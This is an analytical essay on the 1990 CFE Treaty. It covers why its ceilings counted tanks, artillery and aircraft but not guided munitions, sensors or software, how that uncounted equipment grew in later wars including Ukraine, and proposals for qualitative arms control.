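Other parts of the mandate led the talks to focus on armour. The parties gave priority to eliminating the capability for surprise attack and large-scale offensive action, and agreed to put "particular emphasis" at first on the forces most directly connected with that aim. They also promised to exchange enough information for "a meaningful comparison of the capabilities" of their forces, but later agreed to share only a few technical details on each tank, far too little for such a comparison.

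### Armour and the seizure of territory

NATO explained its choice of weapons repeatedly before the talks opened. In March 1988 the allies said the most worrying part of the Soviet threat was the ability to seize territory. They said this ability depended on highly mobile forces with heavy firepower near the border, and that tanks and artillery were among the most decisive weapons. NATO's *Statement issued by the North Atlantic Council on Conventional Arms Control* (1988), published that December, added armoured troop carriers to the list. The allies proposed a limit of about 40,000 tanks in Europe, close to half the existing number, with no country holding more than about 12,000. The treaty set similar limits of 40,000 tanks in total and 13,300 for any one country.

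Individual governments said the same. On the day the negotiations opened, President Bush called them a chance to correct an imbalance that strongly favoured the Warsaw Pact (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1989).

These public statements were meant to persuade, but the treaty's contents match them closely. They are good evidence of why NATO put tanks and guns first, but weaker evidence of why it left other things out. In March 1988 the allies conceded that "other elements of combat capability could prove to be similarly significant". For example, a radar aircraft can find either an approaching column or a gap in a defence, and guided missiles can close a defender's airfields on the first morning of a war.

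NATO's list of offensive weapons also suited its own interests, since its December statement noted that the East had its "massive preponderance" in exactly these systems. NATO would have started with tanks whether it cared only about preventing an invasion or only about its own advantage, so the choice of tanks cannot show which concern came first.

### What inspectors could count

In the March statement, NATO wrote that not all items were suitable for limits, "if only for technical reasons". This was the closest it came to giving a reason for leaving equipment out. The allies did not say which items or which reasons they meant. The most natural reading is that limits on some items would be hard to verify, although the allies may also have meant that the items would be hard to define.

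The practical argument for leaving out munitions is strong. An inspector at a tank regiment can count the tanks and compare the total with the number the owner has declared. To check a ceiling on guided shells, an inspector would have to open crates in ammunition depots, where guided and unguided shells of the same calibre may be stored together. A few lorries could move a thousand guided shells overnight, and an army that fires some in training changes its total every month. Many laser-guided bombs are ordinary bombs to which a ground crew has attached a seeker and fins, so an air force can store the bombs and kits separately and declare no guided bombs.

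Limits on software would have been even harder to verify, because a new program in a fire-control computer, or in the radios that pass on a target's position, need not change anything an inspector can see. Each side would have had to let the other examine its programs, exposing weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

Governments would probably have estimated their rivals' stocks of guided missiles in depots far less accurately than tanks and guns, which were already difficult to count. The Congressional Budget Office described one dispute over the count in a memorandum printed after the *Statement of Ambassador R. James Woolsey*, the chief American negotiator. Some NATO officials believed that the Soviet Union had understated its holdings at signature by as many as 40,000 weapons, apparently because American intelligence had lost track of equipment moved east of the Urals. Three months later,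 the gap between the American estimates and the Soviet figures had shrunk to less than 2,000 to 3,000.

A month before the signing, the negotiators still disagreed about what inspectors would inspect. The Americans wanted to base the number of inspections on declared sites. The Soviets wanted to base it on military units, and their army often kept several units at one site. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Ambassador Grinevsky on Soviet Negotiations*, the compromise was to count units but let inspectors see the whole site, except for areas belonging only to another unit. Lynn Hansen, an American negotiator, wrote the last parts of the text with a Soviet colleague in his New York hotel room. President Bush had said he would not attend the Paris summit without a finished treaty, so little time was left for anything more complicated.

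The difficulty of verification is a convincing reason for leaving out shells, portable missiles and software, but a poor one for leaving out radar aircraft. The American air force planned to buy only about ten E-8 radar aircraft, and inspectors could have counted them more easily than any tank fleet. Large missile launchers and armoured vehicles carrying air defence missiles are also easy to count. The United States and the Soviet Union already had experience of inspecting missiles under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, which eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. That ban was easier to verify than a ceiling would have been, because one missile in the wrong place proved a breach. But the CFE parties also agreed to remove aiming systems and wiring from helicopters under supervision, so they were willing to inspect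 small components attached to a platform.

### NATO's technical lead

NATO gave no sign that it would accept limits on modernisation. In the March statement that proposed cuts, the allies also promised to keep their forces "effective and up-to-date" and to cooperate more closely on weapons research and production. They said that arms control and defence policy should remain in harmony. Heinz Kessler, East Germany's defence minister, complained in an article translated in the Foreign Broadcast Information Service's *JPRS Report* (1988) that NATO's spring resolutions emphasised developing new and ever more perfect weapons. In a 1989 declaration circulated by the United Nations, the allies repeated that they would keep their forces up to date where necessary.

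Equal limits on numbers suited NATO because it had better equipment. The Congressional Budget Office expected NATO's "historical edge in the quality of its weapons" to give it an advantage once the two sides had the same number. It used the American army's weapon scores to estimate the balance of ground forces in Central Europe. In 1988 the Warsaw Pact led by about 1.5 to 1. By early 1991, with the Pact collapsing, NATO was roughly equal to the Soviet Union alone, and the treaty's reductions would give NATO a lead of about 1.7 to 1. The scores leave out sensors and networks, and including them would probably have widened NATO's lead.

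This estimate of the treaty's effect cannot show what NATO's negotiators intended. NATO did not discuss a ceiling on guided weapons, even to reject one, in either of its two 1988 statements. Its commitment to modernisation suggests, but does not prove, that it would have refused to trade away its technical lead.

The evidence about navies is more direct. NATO depended on ships to bring reinforcements across the Atlantic, and the United States insisted on leaving naval forces out. The Warsaw Pact tried to bring them into a separate negotiation on confidence-building measures among all 35 CSCE states. Varga (1988), Hungary's ambassador, circulated a statement by the Pact's foreign ministers in his *Letter dated 31 October 1988 addressed to the President of the Conference*. The ministers wanted advance notice of independent air and naval activities, observers to watch them, and zones of confidence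 that would include the seas around Europe.

The ministers also suggested exploring a freeze on military budgets, followed by cuts. A freeze might have slowed the development of new sensors and missiles without anyone having to count them, although the ministers did not give this as their reason. Their statement proposed no ceiling on guided munitions or command systems.

Naval forces became an issue again after the signing, when Moscow said that three army divisions now belonged to naval infantry, coastal defence and the strategic rocket forces, and that their roughly 3,000 tanks and other weapons did not count toward the treaty's ceilings. An American official told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the Soviet General Staff wanted to remind Washington that the treaty excluded navies "as we demanded".

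### The dispute over aircraft

The two sides argued most openly over aircraft when deciding which capabilities to count. In its statement of December 1988, NATO named only ground weapons. Yazov, the Soviet defence minister, had complained about this kind of one-sided agenda that July. By July 1989 NATO had agreed to include combat aircraft, helicopters and troops, but the two sides then disagreed about which aircraft to include.

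NATO wanted to count every aircraft that could fly and deliver munitions. The Soviet side wanted to classify aircraft by mission and exclude defensive interceptors and combat aircraft used for training, since these did not support ground forces. Oleg Grinevsky, the chief Soviet negotiator, told reporters that including interceptors was "totally at odds" with limiting the talks to offensive weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). He had a point, because NATO had justified its list of ground weapons by their use in an offensive but chose aircraft by what they could do. NATO replied that excluding aircraft by mission would create a loophole, because a country could change an aircraft's mission without changing the aircraft.

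The Soviet Union had also transferred about 500 land-based aircraft to its navy and wanted them left out of the ceilings as a counterweight to NATO's carrier aircraft. NATO objected that the transferred aircraft could still attack targets on land.

A Soviet planning paper held by the National Security Archive shows that Moscow wanted "a compromise solution on aviation" with James Baker, the American Secretary of State. As late as September 1990, Baker said publicly that the treaty might have to leave combat aircraft for later talks. He and Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed by early October. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they allowed any one country 5,150 combat aircraft, which was the Soviet High Command's minimum. On 15 October the negotiators in Vienna set the limit for each bloc at 6,800. A separate political declaration allowed each bloc another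 430 land-based naval aircraft, of which any one country could have up to 400.

Yazov had wanted aircraft in the talks so that NATO would have to give something up. But when the treaty was signed, NATO declared 5,939 combat aircraft and could add 861, while the Pact declared 8,372 and had to remove 1,572.

The dispute lasted until a month before the signing even though both sides had agreed that each aircraft would count as one. Negotiations over the relative value of a radar aircraft and a missile battery would very likely have taken longer. NATO's position on aircraft also shows that it did not try to exclude from the treaty every category in which it had better equipment. It could accept a ceiling on aircraft because it remained free to improve the ones it kept.

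### What Moscow hoped to gain

Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held its workshop on Soviet policy on 20 July 1989, while the treaty was still being negotiated. According to Pilat and Garrity, the participants agreed that Moscow was trying to slow the West's military use of new technology. This was clearest in its campaign against the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American programme for defences against nuclear missiles, but they believed it also applied to advanced conventional weapons. The listed speakers all worked for American agencies or research organisations, so their agreement is evidence of what informed outsiders thought rather than a record of Soviet decisions.

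They disagreed about what Moscow would do with the time it gained. One group thought the Soviet military was preparing to compete on quality later. In its view, the tanks Moscow was offering to give up might be "wasting assets" that were losing their value anyway, and a smaller army with better technology could be a net gain, provided that arms control and politics held back the West. The group described a bargain between the generals and Mikhail Gorbachev, in which the army would accept painful cuts now in return for modernised industry and better-educated recruits later. It also argued that, even with its advantage in numbers, the Soviet army could no longer carry out the rapid offensive it preferred, so its generals had less reason to defend that advantage.

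The other group thought this ignored how weak the Soviet economy was and how much influence the generals had lost. Gorbachev had announced unilateral troop cuts in December 1988 although the military was on record against them, and officers could not be confident of any benefit in the 1990s. Building an industry able to produce advanced weapons in quantity would take decades. These participants believed the political leaders did not expect to win a high-technology competition and hoped to avoid one.

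Later testimony supports the second group on Gorbachev's motives. In a March 1994 interview, Grinevsky said that the Soviet Union needed time and resources for its economy, and that it had to remove the West's biggest fear, the size of the Soviet army in Europe. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he recalled that only Shevardnadze really supported the CFE Treaty, while nearly everyone else objected to giving up an "overwhelming military advantage". If he was right, most of the Soviet leadership did not think its tanks were losing their value. But Grinevsky was a diplomat describing his own success several years later, and he had often argued with the military.

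Some evidence also supports the first group. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, which publishes an extract from the minutes of the Pact ministers' meeting of July 1988, concludes that the Pact was planning a smaller, more advanced army with weapons that could compete with the West's. Both groups may have been right, since officers could plan for better weapons while Gorbachev hoped to avoid paying for them.

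Neither account directly explains why Moscow accepted a treaty that did not limit the technology it feared. It may have hoped to get the same result through politics. Members of the first group thought Soviet diplomacy aimed to reduce tension and so weaken the West's incentive to spend money on promising but expensive weapons. If Western parliaments cut their defence budgets, Moscow would not need a clause on guided missiles. The General Staff may also have been unwilling to limit weapons it wanted for itself. Both suggestions fit the known motives, but the workshop's report cites no Soviet decision to leave such weapons out.

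The participants expected Moscow to keep seeking formal restrictions on Western military technology, but the treaty's provision for further talks gave Moscow little help. A Senate committee report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists mentions limits on troop strength and aerial inspection as aims of the next round, but not munitions or sensors.

### Categories in which the Pact led

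The omissions also protected some of the Pact's own advantages. It had a large lead in tactical missile launchers, most of which fell outside the treaty. By NATO's figures, though not by its own, it also led in anti-tank weapons.

At least one proposal covered a broader list of weapons. Defense & Disarmament Alternatives (1989) describes a plan by Jonathan Dean, a former American negotiator at the troop talks, to halve offensive weapons over ten years. The plan included tactical surface-to-surface missiles along with tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, helicopters and aircraft. By the Pact's figures, halving each side's missile launchers would have removed 804 from the Pact and 68 from NATO.

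NATO had its own reason to be cautious about limiting missiles. It relied on nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and in March 1988 it ruled out any proposal that would erode that deterrent. A low ceiling on launchers might have eroded it, because NATO's Lance launchers could fire nuclear missiles.

In a November 1987 letter, Gorbachev proposed removing imbalances by cutting the arms of "the power that is in the lead". Applying this rule to all equipment would have required the Soviet Union to give up most of its missile launchers as well as its surplus tanks, and NATO to give up part of its lead in sensors and guided weapons.

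## What grew outside the ceilings after 1990?

The parties to the CFE Treaty declared their tanks, guns and aircraft to one another every year, so the fall in counted equipment is easy to follow. They did not have to declare guided bombs, radar aircraft or data links. The evidence on those comes from wars, budgets and occasional official tallies, and although it is patchy, it clearly shows growth.

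### Tanks and aircraft after the treaty

The January 2008 American fact sheet *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* reports that more than 69,000 major weapons were eliminated in 30 countries. The Arms Control Association gives a figure of just over 52,000 between 1992 and 2008. The fact sheet includes weapons that states removed under related commitments, which may explain part of the difference.

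Most states also stayed well below what the treaty allowed. The figures below come from the Arms Control Association (1999) and cover NATO's sixteen members plus Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic, which were about to join.

| Category | Allowed | Held on 1 January 1999 | Share of allowance used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 22,664 | 16,540 | 73% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 35,039 | 25,185 | 72% |
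| Artillery pieces | 21,503 | 16,403 | 76% |
| Combat aircraft | 7,532 | 4,587 | 61% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,288 | 1,367 | 60% |

When the treaty was new, NATO's sixteen members declared 5,939 combat aircraft. By January 2007 the treaty covered 22 NATO states, but together they held only 61,281 weapons in the five categories, about 2,800 fewer than the 19 members had held in 1999 and 60 per cent of their allowance. Russia held 23,266, or 82 per cent of its allowance. The Arms Control Association describes 17,955 reductions as voluntary, meaning that the treaty did not require them.

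### Guided weapons in three wars

The clearest measure of capability that the ceilings did not count is the share of American-led forces' air-delivered bombs and missiles that was guided. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), guided weapons made up 8 per cent of the tonnage delivered in the 1991 Gulf War, but 84 per cent of the cost of munitions. Their share by number was slightly below 8 per cent.

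| | Iraq, 1991 | Yugoslavia, 1999 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided munitions used | 14,825 | about 6,700 | 19,948 |
| Share of all bombs and missiles | about 7% | about 27% | 68% |
| Satellite-guided bombs | none | more than 650 | 6,542 |

The columns do not cover exactly the same weapons. The 2003 figures, from the US Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), include British munitions and ship-launched cruise missiles, while the 1991 figures cover only American fixed-wing aircraft. The 1999 total covers American weapons and comes from *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026), a study for the British defence institute RUSI. The official tally when the bombing stopped was higher, at slightly more than a third of 23,000 weapons. These differences are far too small to account for a rise from 7 to 68 per cent.

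Much of the rise came from one cheap device, the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that uses satellite signals to steer an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates. It works in any weather, whereas cloud or smoke can make a laser-guided bomb miss by blocking the laser beam reflected from its target. In 1999 only the B-2 bomber could drop the JDAM, but by 2001, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, practically every American combat aircraft could. The Pentagon's budget for fiscal year 2000 included about 11,000 kits for $306 million, or roughly $28,000 each. By comparison, the Pentagon's target price for its newest Tomahawk cruise missile was about half a million dollars, according to *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007).

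In 2003 the coalition also had large quantities of other equipment outside the treaty's categories. It fired 802 Tomahawks from ships and submarines and 153 cruise missiles from bombers. It had 19 E-3 and 7 E-8 radar aircraft, and it used 88 bombs that scatter Skeet submunitions, which had hit nothing in the Assault Breaker trials of 1982. The US Air Force gives no count of data links, but reports that the communications bandwidth available to its command rose from 113 to 783 megabits. The increase came as the command prepared for war, so it is weak evidence of growth since 1991.

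The United States deployed about 1,600 combat aircraft against Iraq in 1991 and about 700 fighters and bombers in 2003, but the smaller force delivered at least a fifth more guided weapons. An inspector applying the CFE rules would have recorded a fall of more than half in aircraft numbers. Iraq was a much weaker opponent in 2003, so the comparison does not mean that 700 aircraft had become as good as 1,600.

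GAO's review of 1991 also gives reason not to treat the number of guided weapons as a measure of their effect. On average, the coalition delivered 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions on each target that analysts judged destroyed. Pilots told GAO that they often could not tell a tank from a truck, or a live target from one already hit. Damage reports arrived late or not at all, so aircraft bombed the same places again. Target identification and damage assessment had also been weak points in the plans of the 1980s, and buying more bombs did not fix them.

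None of the three wars took place on the territory of a party to the treaty. They show what the United States could do, and much of the same equipment could have flown to Europe within days, but they do not show what any state kept there. No state had to report this, so no record of it exists.

### Russia's slower build-up

Russia inherited the theory of the reconnaissance-strike complex from the Soviet Union but long lacked the weapons. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Russian Efforts to Acquire Precision Conventional Strike and Defense Capability*, published in December 2013, attributes this to poor funding and a run-down arms industry in the 1990s and early 2000s. Work on them sped up after the 2008 war with Georgia, which Russia won, though many Russians thought their army had fought badly.

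According to the foundation's paper, the CFE Treaty covered no carriers of precision weapons except aircraft. This is a fair description for long-range weapons such as cruise missiles, but slightly too strong overall, because the treaty also capped helicopters, howitzers and rocket launchers, which can fire guided weapons.

The paper also estimated that Russia's lag behind the United States in guided bombs and in air- and ship-launched cruise missiles had shrunk from between 10 and 20 years in the 1990s to perhaps five to seven. It put the gap at five years or less in missile defence and only a few years in satellite navigation. It warned that all this depended on money and on how well Russia organised production.

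Later assessments differed on how far Russia had got. FFI's *Russia in the Precision-Strike regime*, a study from Norway's defence research establishment, describes a further push after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. In 2017 Sergei Shoigu, the Russian defence minister, promised 30 times as many high-precision weapons by 2020. Akimenko, in *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence*, concluded from the fighting in Syria and Ukraine that Russia's non-nuclear deterrent had become a reality. Another, more cautious analysis from Chatham House, a London research institute, judged that Russia probably did not have enough of these expensive weapons and that its factories could not match NATO system for system.

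The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 supported the cautious view. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that Russia built only 56 Kh-101s, its main air-launched cruise missile, in 2021. Observers recorded roughly 150 cruise missile strikes in the first month of the invasion, compared with the 955 cruise missiles that the American-led coalition fired in about a month in 2003.

Planning caused part of the shortfall. Russian commanders expected a short war and typically sent five to nine cruise missiles against an airbase, whereas the United States had used 59 against a single Syrian base in 2017. The command network was also slow. Target data went to Moscow, then to a military district, and then into a strike plan covering 24 hours. The Böll estimate was reasonable for the design of individual missiles, but much too generous if it included stocks and the speed of the whole targeting process,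 which were what mattered once the war began.

Guided bombs followed a similar course, but Russia eventually used them in enormous numbers. By December 2025 Ukraine's defence ministry had counted almost 44,000 in eleven months, or about 130 a day. (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite the same count for a figure of more than 40,000 in 2024, so the 2024 total is less certain.) Most were old bombs fitted with add-on wings and satellite guidance. Russia was doing on a large scale what the United States had done with JDAM two decades earlier.

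### The war in Ukraine

Kaushal and Cranny-Evans follow the war up to May 2026. Their account is useful here because both armies had large numbers of counted weapons and steadily added uncounted ones. Some of their figures come from partisan sources, including LostArmour, a pro-Russian website that collects videos of strikes.

Russia had already made a reconnaissance-fire complex work on a small scale in the Donbas in 2014 and 2015, when its units often struck Ukrainian forces within minutes of finding them. In 2022 it had to cover a far larger front, and some Ukrainian soldiers remembered a lag of close to three hours between being spotted and being shelled. Russian commanders relied instead on the volume of fire. Ukrainian troops reported receiving 10 to 20 shells for every one they fired, and one journalist saw 480 unguided rockets land on a single position.

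That method began to fail in the second half of 2022, when Ukraine received HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher. Its guided rockets, which no ceiling had covered, could reach Russian ammunition depots far behind the front. Russia had to scatter its ammunition stores and could no longer fire as quickly. Ukrainian guns with satellite-guided shells and better radars then drove Russian artillery back, until it was based tens of kilometres from the front and moved up only to fire.

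Russia's answer was the Lancet, a small drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A second drone usually finds the target, relays the signal and films the result, so a few operators can handle every step from finding the target to assessing the damage. LostArmour recorded 898 Lancet strikes across 2022 and 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, about 1,300 of them against guns and rocket launchers. The Lancet is more a munition than an aircraft, so it would probably not have counted under the treaty, but it made weapons that did count less valuable. Ukrainian crews hid their howitzers under layers of netting, moved them between shelters, and left them after firing in case a Lancet came.

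Kaushal and Cranny-Evans examined whether Lancets allowed Russia to fire fewer shells by comparing weekly Lancet strikes with weekly shelling in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have less shelling, but the correlations, between −0.28 and −0.31, account for at most a tenth of the variation. The researchers also tested whether a rise in Lancet strikes came one to three weeks before a fall in shelling. The estimates were consistent with this, but none was statistically significant. They advise caution about expecting cheap precision weapons to remove the burden of supplying artillery, and their figures hardly support a stronger conclusion.

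The quantities support that caution. In the summer of 2024, with the help of North Korean ammunition, Russia was firing about 45,000 rounds of all types a day. The website LostArmour recorded an average of five Lancet strikes a day that year. Even if it missed most of them, Russia was still fighting mainly with unguided shells. Russian forces used glide bombs, drones and artillery together in the battles for Bakhmut, Avdiivka and Chasiv Yar. Soviet theorists in the 1980s correctly predicted that precise weapons would force armies to scatter into small units with gaps between them. They also expected guided munitions to replace massed artillery, which has happened only in part.

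Jamming explains some of this. First-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera in the nose, now attack many of the soft targets that artillery used to hit. According to one pro-Ukrainian account, 43 per cent of their missions succeed, 31 per cent fail because of jamming, and 10 per cent fail because the warhead does not explode. Both armies have turned to drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. Near Pokrovsk, Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators using a radio frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover, and several villages fell before the defenders adapted.

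Each army's choice of targets is the clearest sign of how much the uncounted equipment matters. Rubicon, a Russian drone organisation, concentrates on Ukrainian drone crews, small radars, jammers, communications and supply routes up to 40 kilometres behind the front. By one account from 2025, it had destroyed 70 per cent of the drone units in one Ukrainian brigade. The crews are valuable targets because without them the brigade cannot see what is coming or direct its guns.

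Long-range attacks changed in the same way. From late 2022 Russia supplemented its small stock of cruise missiles with the Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that it later built itself as the Geran. The missiles usually strike first and the drones follow, apparently to hit the same places again and prevent repairs. In 2024 an average of 3.6 drone strikes followed each missile strike in an area, rising to seven by 2026. These attacks can wear down a power grid in a long war, but they are less suited to a short war with NATO, for which Russian planners still want missiles that are very likely to reach their targets.

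All this has not enabled Russia to break through. It can suppress Ukrainian positions without the bombardments of 2022, but it lacks skilled, mobile troops to exploit the gaps, and Ukrainian drones attack whatever moves forward. Around Kupyansk, Russian groups that got past the front often ended up surrounded. The treaty's negotiators were right that an army needs vehicles and troops to seize territory, and no one in Ukraine has done so with drones alone. But the number of vehicles an army has is now a poor guide to whether it can advance, which depends much more on which side has the better sensors, jammers and guided weapons on a given stretch of front.

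Capped and uncapped equipment also depend on each other too closely to be valued separately. A glide bomb needs a Su-34 to carry it, and the treaty capped that category of aircraft. The bomb lets the Su-34 attack from 40 to 70 kilometres away, beyond the reach of most Ukrainian air defences. In the summer of 2023, Ka-52 attack helicopters with guided missiles did heavy damage to Ukrainian columns, especially where minefields had stopped them beyond the cover of their own air defences.

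### Did the ceilings cause the growth?

Counted equipment fell and uncounted equipment grew, and the first may have caused the second. Within a year of the treaty's signing, Krause (1991), in *Post-Helsinki Conventional Arms Control*, listed technologies it did not cover, including stealth aircraft, "smart" missiles and mobile air defences, and wrote that its limits "may also serve to channel R&D and innovation" towards them. He raised this as a possibility while arguing for limits on quality, and his only illustration was a Soviet worry that NATO might add armour and a bigger gun to a vehicle just under the weight of a tank.

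A ceiling on tanks could plausibly lead a state to buy missiles instead, but only if it would otherwise have bought more tanks. Most of the treaty's members were below their limits. In 1999 NATO and its three new members could have added more than 6,000 tanks without exceeding any bloc-wide limit, but they chose to keep cutting. Krause also thought that the generous ceiling on aircraft might encourage states to shift towards combat aircraft, and that did not happen either. By 1999 NATO was using a smaller share of its allowance for aircraft and helicopters than for any other category.

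The treaty's regional limits constrained Russia on its northern and southern flanks. Moscow demanded looser limits, partly obtained them in 1996, and then exceeded those too. The sources on Russia's precision programmes do not mention whether it also bought missiles to make up for tanks it could not station there.

A second difficulty is that most of the important programmes were older than the treaty. Watts dates the first guided munitions recognisable as modern to 1943, and the first successful network of sensors and weapons to the radar defence of Britain in 1940. American aircraft were dropping laser-guided bombs by 1968. Assault Breaker and ATACMS also came before the CFE talks. JDAM came later, but Air & Space Forces Magazine traces it to a decision by the Air Force's leaders, made before the 1991 Gulf War had ended, that they needed an accurate all-weather weapon.

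Watts compared several parts of the American armed forces to explain why some adopted guided weapons decades before others. He attributed the difference to their targets and habits. A submarine can turn, dive and hide, so an unguided torpedo has little chance of hitting it, and American submariners began changing to guided torpedoes before the Second World War ended. A tank shell arrives before the target tank can move out of the way, so tank crews still relied on unguided shells in 2007. Fighter pilots who took pride in dive-bombing were slow to accept laser-guided bombs, even after the bombs had proved effective in Vietnam. If ceilings had been the main cause, tank forces, which the treaty capped, should have been under more pressure to change than submarine forces, which it did not cover.

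Spending outside Europe points to the same conclusion. The treaty placed no limit on American forces in the United States, the Pacific or the Middle East, so Washington could have bought as many tanks as it liked for them, but it invested heavily in guided weapons there too. The war over Kosovo had used up stocks, so Congress provided emergency money, and the Pentagon's programme for the following year included $1.2 billion for precision munitions. Krause also observed that the United States relied on its technical lead against opponents outside Europe and would be unlikely to give it up. This explains American spending better than his remark about the ceilings does.

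Russia's record fits the idea even less well. Russia was slow to develop precision weapons during the 1990s, when it accepted the ceilings. The work sped up after the war of August 2008, eight months after Moscow had suspended its participation in the treaty, and mass production came only after 2022. Funding, the example of American air campaigns and Russia's own disappointments in battle are enough to explain that sequence without the treaty.

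The evidence does not rule out a more modest version of Krause's claim. Once the treaty had made a massive tank offensive less likely, governments had less reason to pay for large armies, and a smaller army has more to gain from improving each weapon. Soviet tank production was already falling, from 3,500 in 1988 to an expected 800 in 1991. But the collapse of the Soviet economy and of the Warsaw Pact had a similar effect at the same time, and no one has found a way to separate the treaty's share, which was probably small.

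## How could such equipment be brought under an agreement?

Krause suspected that the CFE ceilings might push innovation towards uncounted weapons, and he set out ways of limiting such weapons. His 1991 article, which began as a discussion paper for a NATO working group, orders these by how far they depart from existing practice, from exchanging more information to limits on modernisation, then on production, and then on research and testing. In his notes he cites a definition of qualitative controls as constraints on weapons "that fit into an agreed-upon performance category". Under that definition, weapons would be classed by what they can do, such as how far they fly, rather than by the type of vehicle that carries them.

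He cited SALT I, the 1972 nuclear agreement, as a warning. It limited the number of American and Soviet missile launchers but not their quality. Missiles then became more accurate and carried several warheads each, until Americans feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy their land-based force.

Krause nevertheless thought the military case for qualitative limits was the weakest of the four he made, because a Soviet attack was no longer likely. He put more weight on money, technology and the fragile politics of Eastern Europe. The real cost of a weapon had been rising by about 5 per cent a year, so an army that bought half as many weapons would spend as much as before within about fourteen years.

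### Exchanging information

In 1990 the members of the CSCE adopted the Vienna Document, a set of transparency measures covering military forces, budgets and large exercises. Krause wanted to add production rates, deployment plans and replacement programmes for treaty-limited equipment. A government would then know several years ahead that its neighbour was buying a better tank. Much of this information was already public in the West, and governments could leave out prices and technical details.

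The United States had tried to go further in the CFE negotiations by proposing to monitor production plants inside the treaty's area, but it dropped the idea after its NATO allies objected. Krause does not give their reasons, but one was presumably that the area ended at the Atlantic, so inspectors would have visited factories in Britain, France and West Germany but none in America. He thought such a measure would probably be acceptable only if it also covered the continental United States.

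The Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2013 paper on Russia's precision weapons makes the fullest case for transparency in place of ceilings. It argues that numerical limits suit tanks because a hundred extra make little difference in Europe, while a hundred extra launchers or aircraft with long-range guided weapons might. A ceiling on these would therefore need a very exact count, of the kind the United States and Russia use for strategic nuclear weapons. But guided weapons are small, and many have the same dimensions as unguided ones.

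Regional limits have a similar weakness, because an air force can fly its weapons from Siberia or the United States to Europe at short notice, and a submarine can fire cruise missiles from outside the area. According to the paper, Washington was also unlikely to accept limits on air and missile defences, even though such defences make a force with long-range missiles more threatening by protecting it from retaliation.

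Its alternative was to extend the Vienna Document to long-range precision weapons, including those at sea, in the United States and east of the Urals. States would describe the general characteristics of these weapons and give notice before moving them. They would base the length of notice on the estimated time each weapon would take to reach Europe. They would also promise not to move large numbers at once, and might accept loose limits on how many they could gather in one place.

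This would work better for some weapons than for others. A missile brigade that travels by rail might take a week or more to arrive, which is enough time for a warning to be useful. A bomber based 3,000 kilometres away and flying at 800 km/h arrives in less than four hours.

The main objection to transparency measures is that states evade them when openness is most needed. *Under the gun*, an analysis by the European think tank ECFR, criticises states for applying the Vienna Document selectively and says that attempts to restore trust with Russia "seem doomed to fail" after its annexation of Crimea. For example, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops for the 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document requires a state to invite observers. Western governments believed the true number was several times higher.

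American politics was another obstacle. When the Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty in 2010, it attached a resolution that, in the foundation's account, ruled out further limits on conventional strike weapons and missile defences. The paper expressed the hope that experts could do the preparatory work before Russia had many such weapons. They had little time. Russia demonstrated long-range precision strikes in Syria in late 2015 and early 2016 (Sokov 2017, *Russia's New Conventional Capability*).

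### Restricting modernisation

Krause named eight technologies that Europe's states might agree not to deploy, or to deploy only in small numbers:

- stealth aircraft
- hypervelocity guided missiles
- "smart" missiles
- new air-to-surface missiles
- tactical missile launchers
- mobile air defences
- defences against tactical ballistic missiles
- guns and other weapons using "futuristic" technologies, such as directed energy

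He wrote that the CFE Treaty covered none of these, which is not quite right, since a stealth bomber would have counted as one combat aircraft like any other. The list also has a large gap because it omits radar aircraft, reconnaissance sensors and command networks, although the article elsewhere mentions "real-time battlefield control systems" as one of the great changes in modern war.

A weapon belonged on the list if it seemed suited to a first strike or was likely to make neighbours buy something similar. Krause thought the parties would have to negotiate which weapons qualified, together with their military doctrines, because so much depended on how each weapon looked to the other side. He wanted them to start by presuming that a more capable weapon harmed security, unless someone could prove otherwise.

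That presumption would be hard to apply, even to his own examples. He admits that some of the eight technologies might be stabilising. Several Western strategists of the time wanted to defend Europe with small, dispersed units that had guided missiles and good communications but few tanks. The same missiles would look threatening in an army that also had plenty of armour. An agreement might therefore encourage states to modernise anti-tank weapons while slowing the modernisation of tanks, which is more useful than a general presumption against new weapons.

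The parties could ban a new weapon, cap its numbers, or restrict particular components such as guns, missiles or armour. Krause suggested that, as a first step, NATO promise not to be the first to fit new weapons to certain types of tank, combat aircraft or helicopter. He also quoted another analyst's view that control is most likely between a weapon's first tests and its mass production. The satellite-guided bomb kits used over Yugoslavia and Iraq reached that stage in the 1990s, when the United States had a long lead and little reason to stop.

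Krause called the difficulty of verifying most such limits "extreme", especially when a state refits a weapon it already has. This is a serious objection because many force multipliers, such as the M-60A3's thermal sight, enter service through refitting. He replied that uncontrolled innovation was too dangerous to ignore, but this does not explain how inspectors could detect a new sight.

### Why the 1999 treaty kept the same categories

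The CFE parties could have added new categories when they renegotiated the treaty in the late 1990s, but the adapted version, which thirty states signed in November 1999, kept the same five. NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia had ended only five months earlier and had shown what satellite-guided bombs could do.

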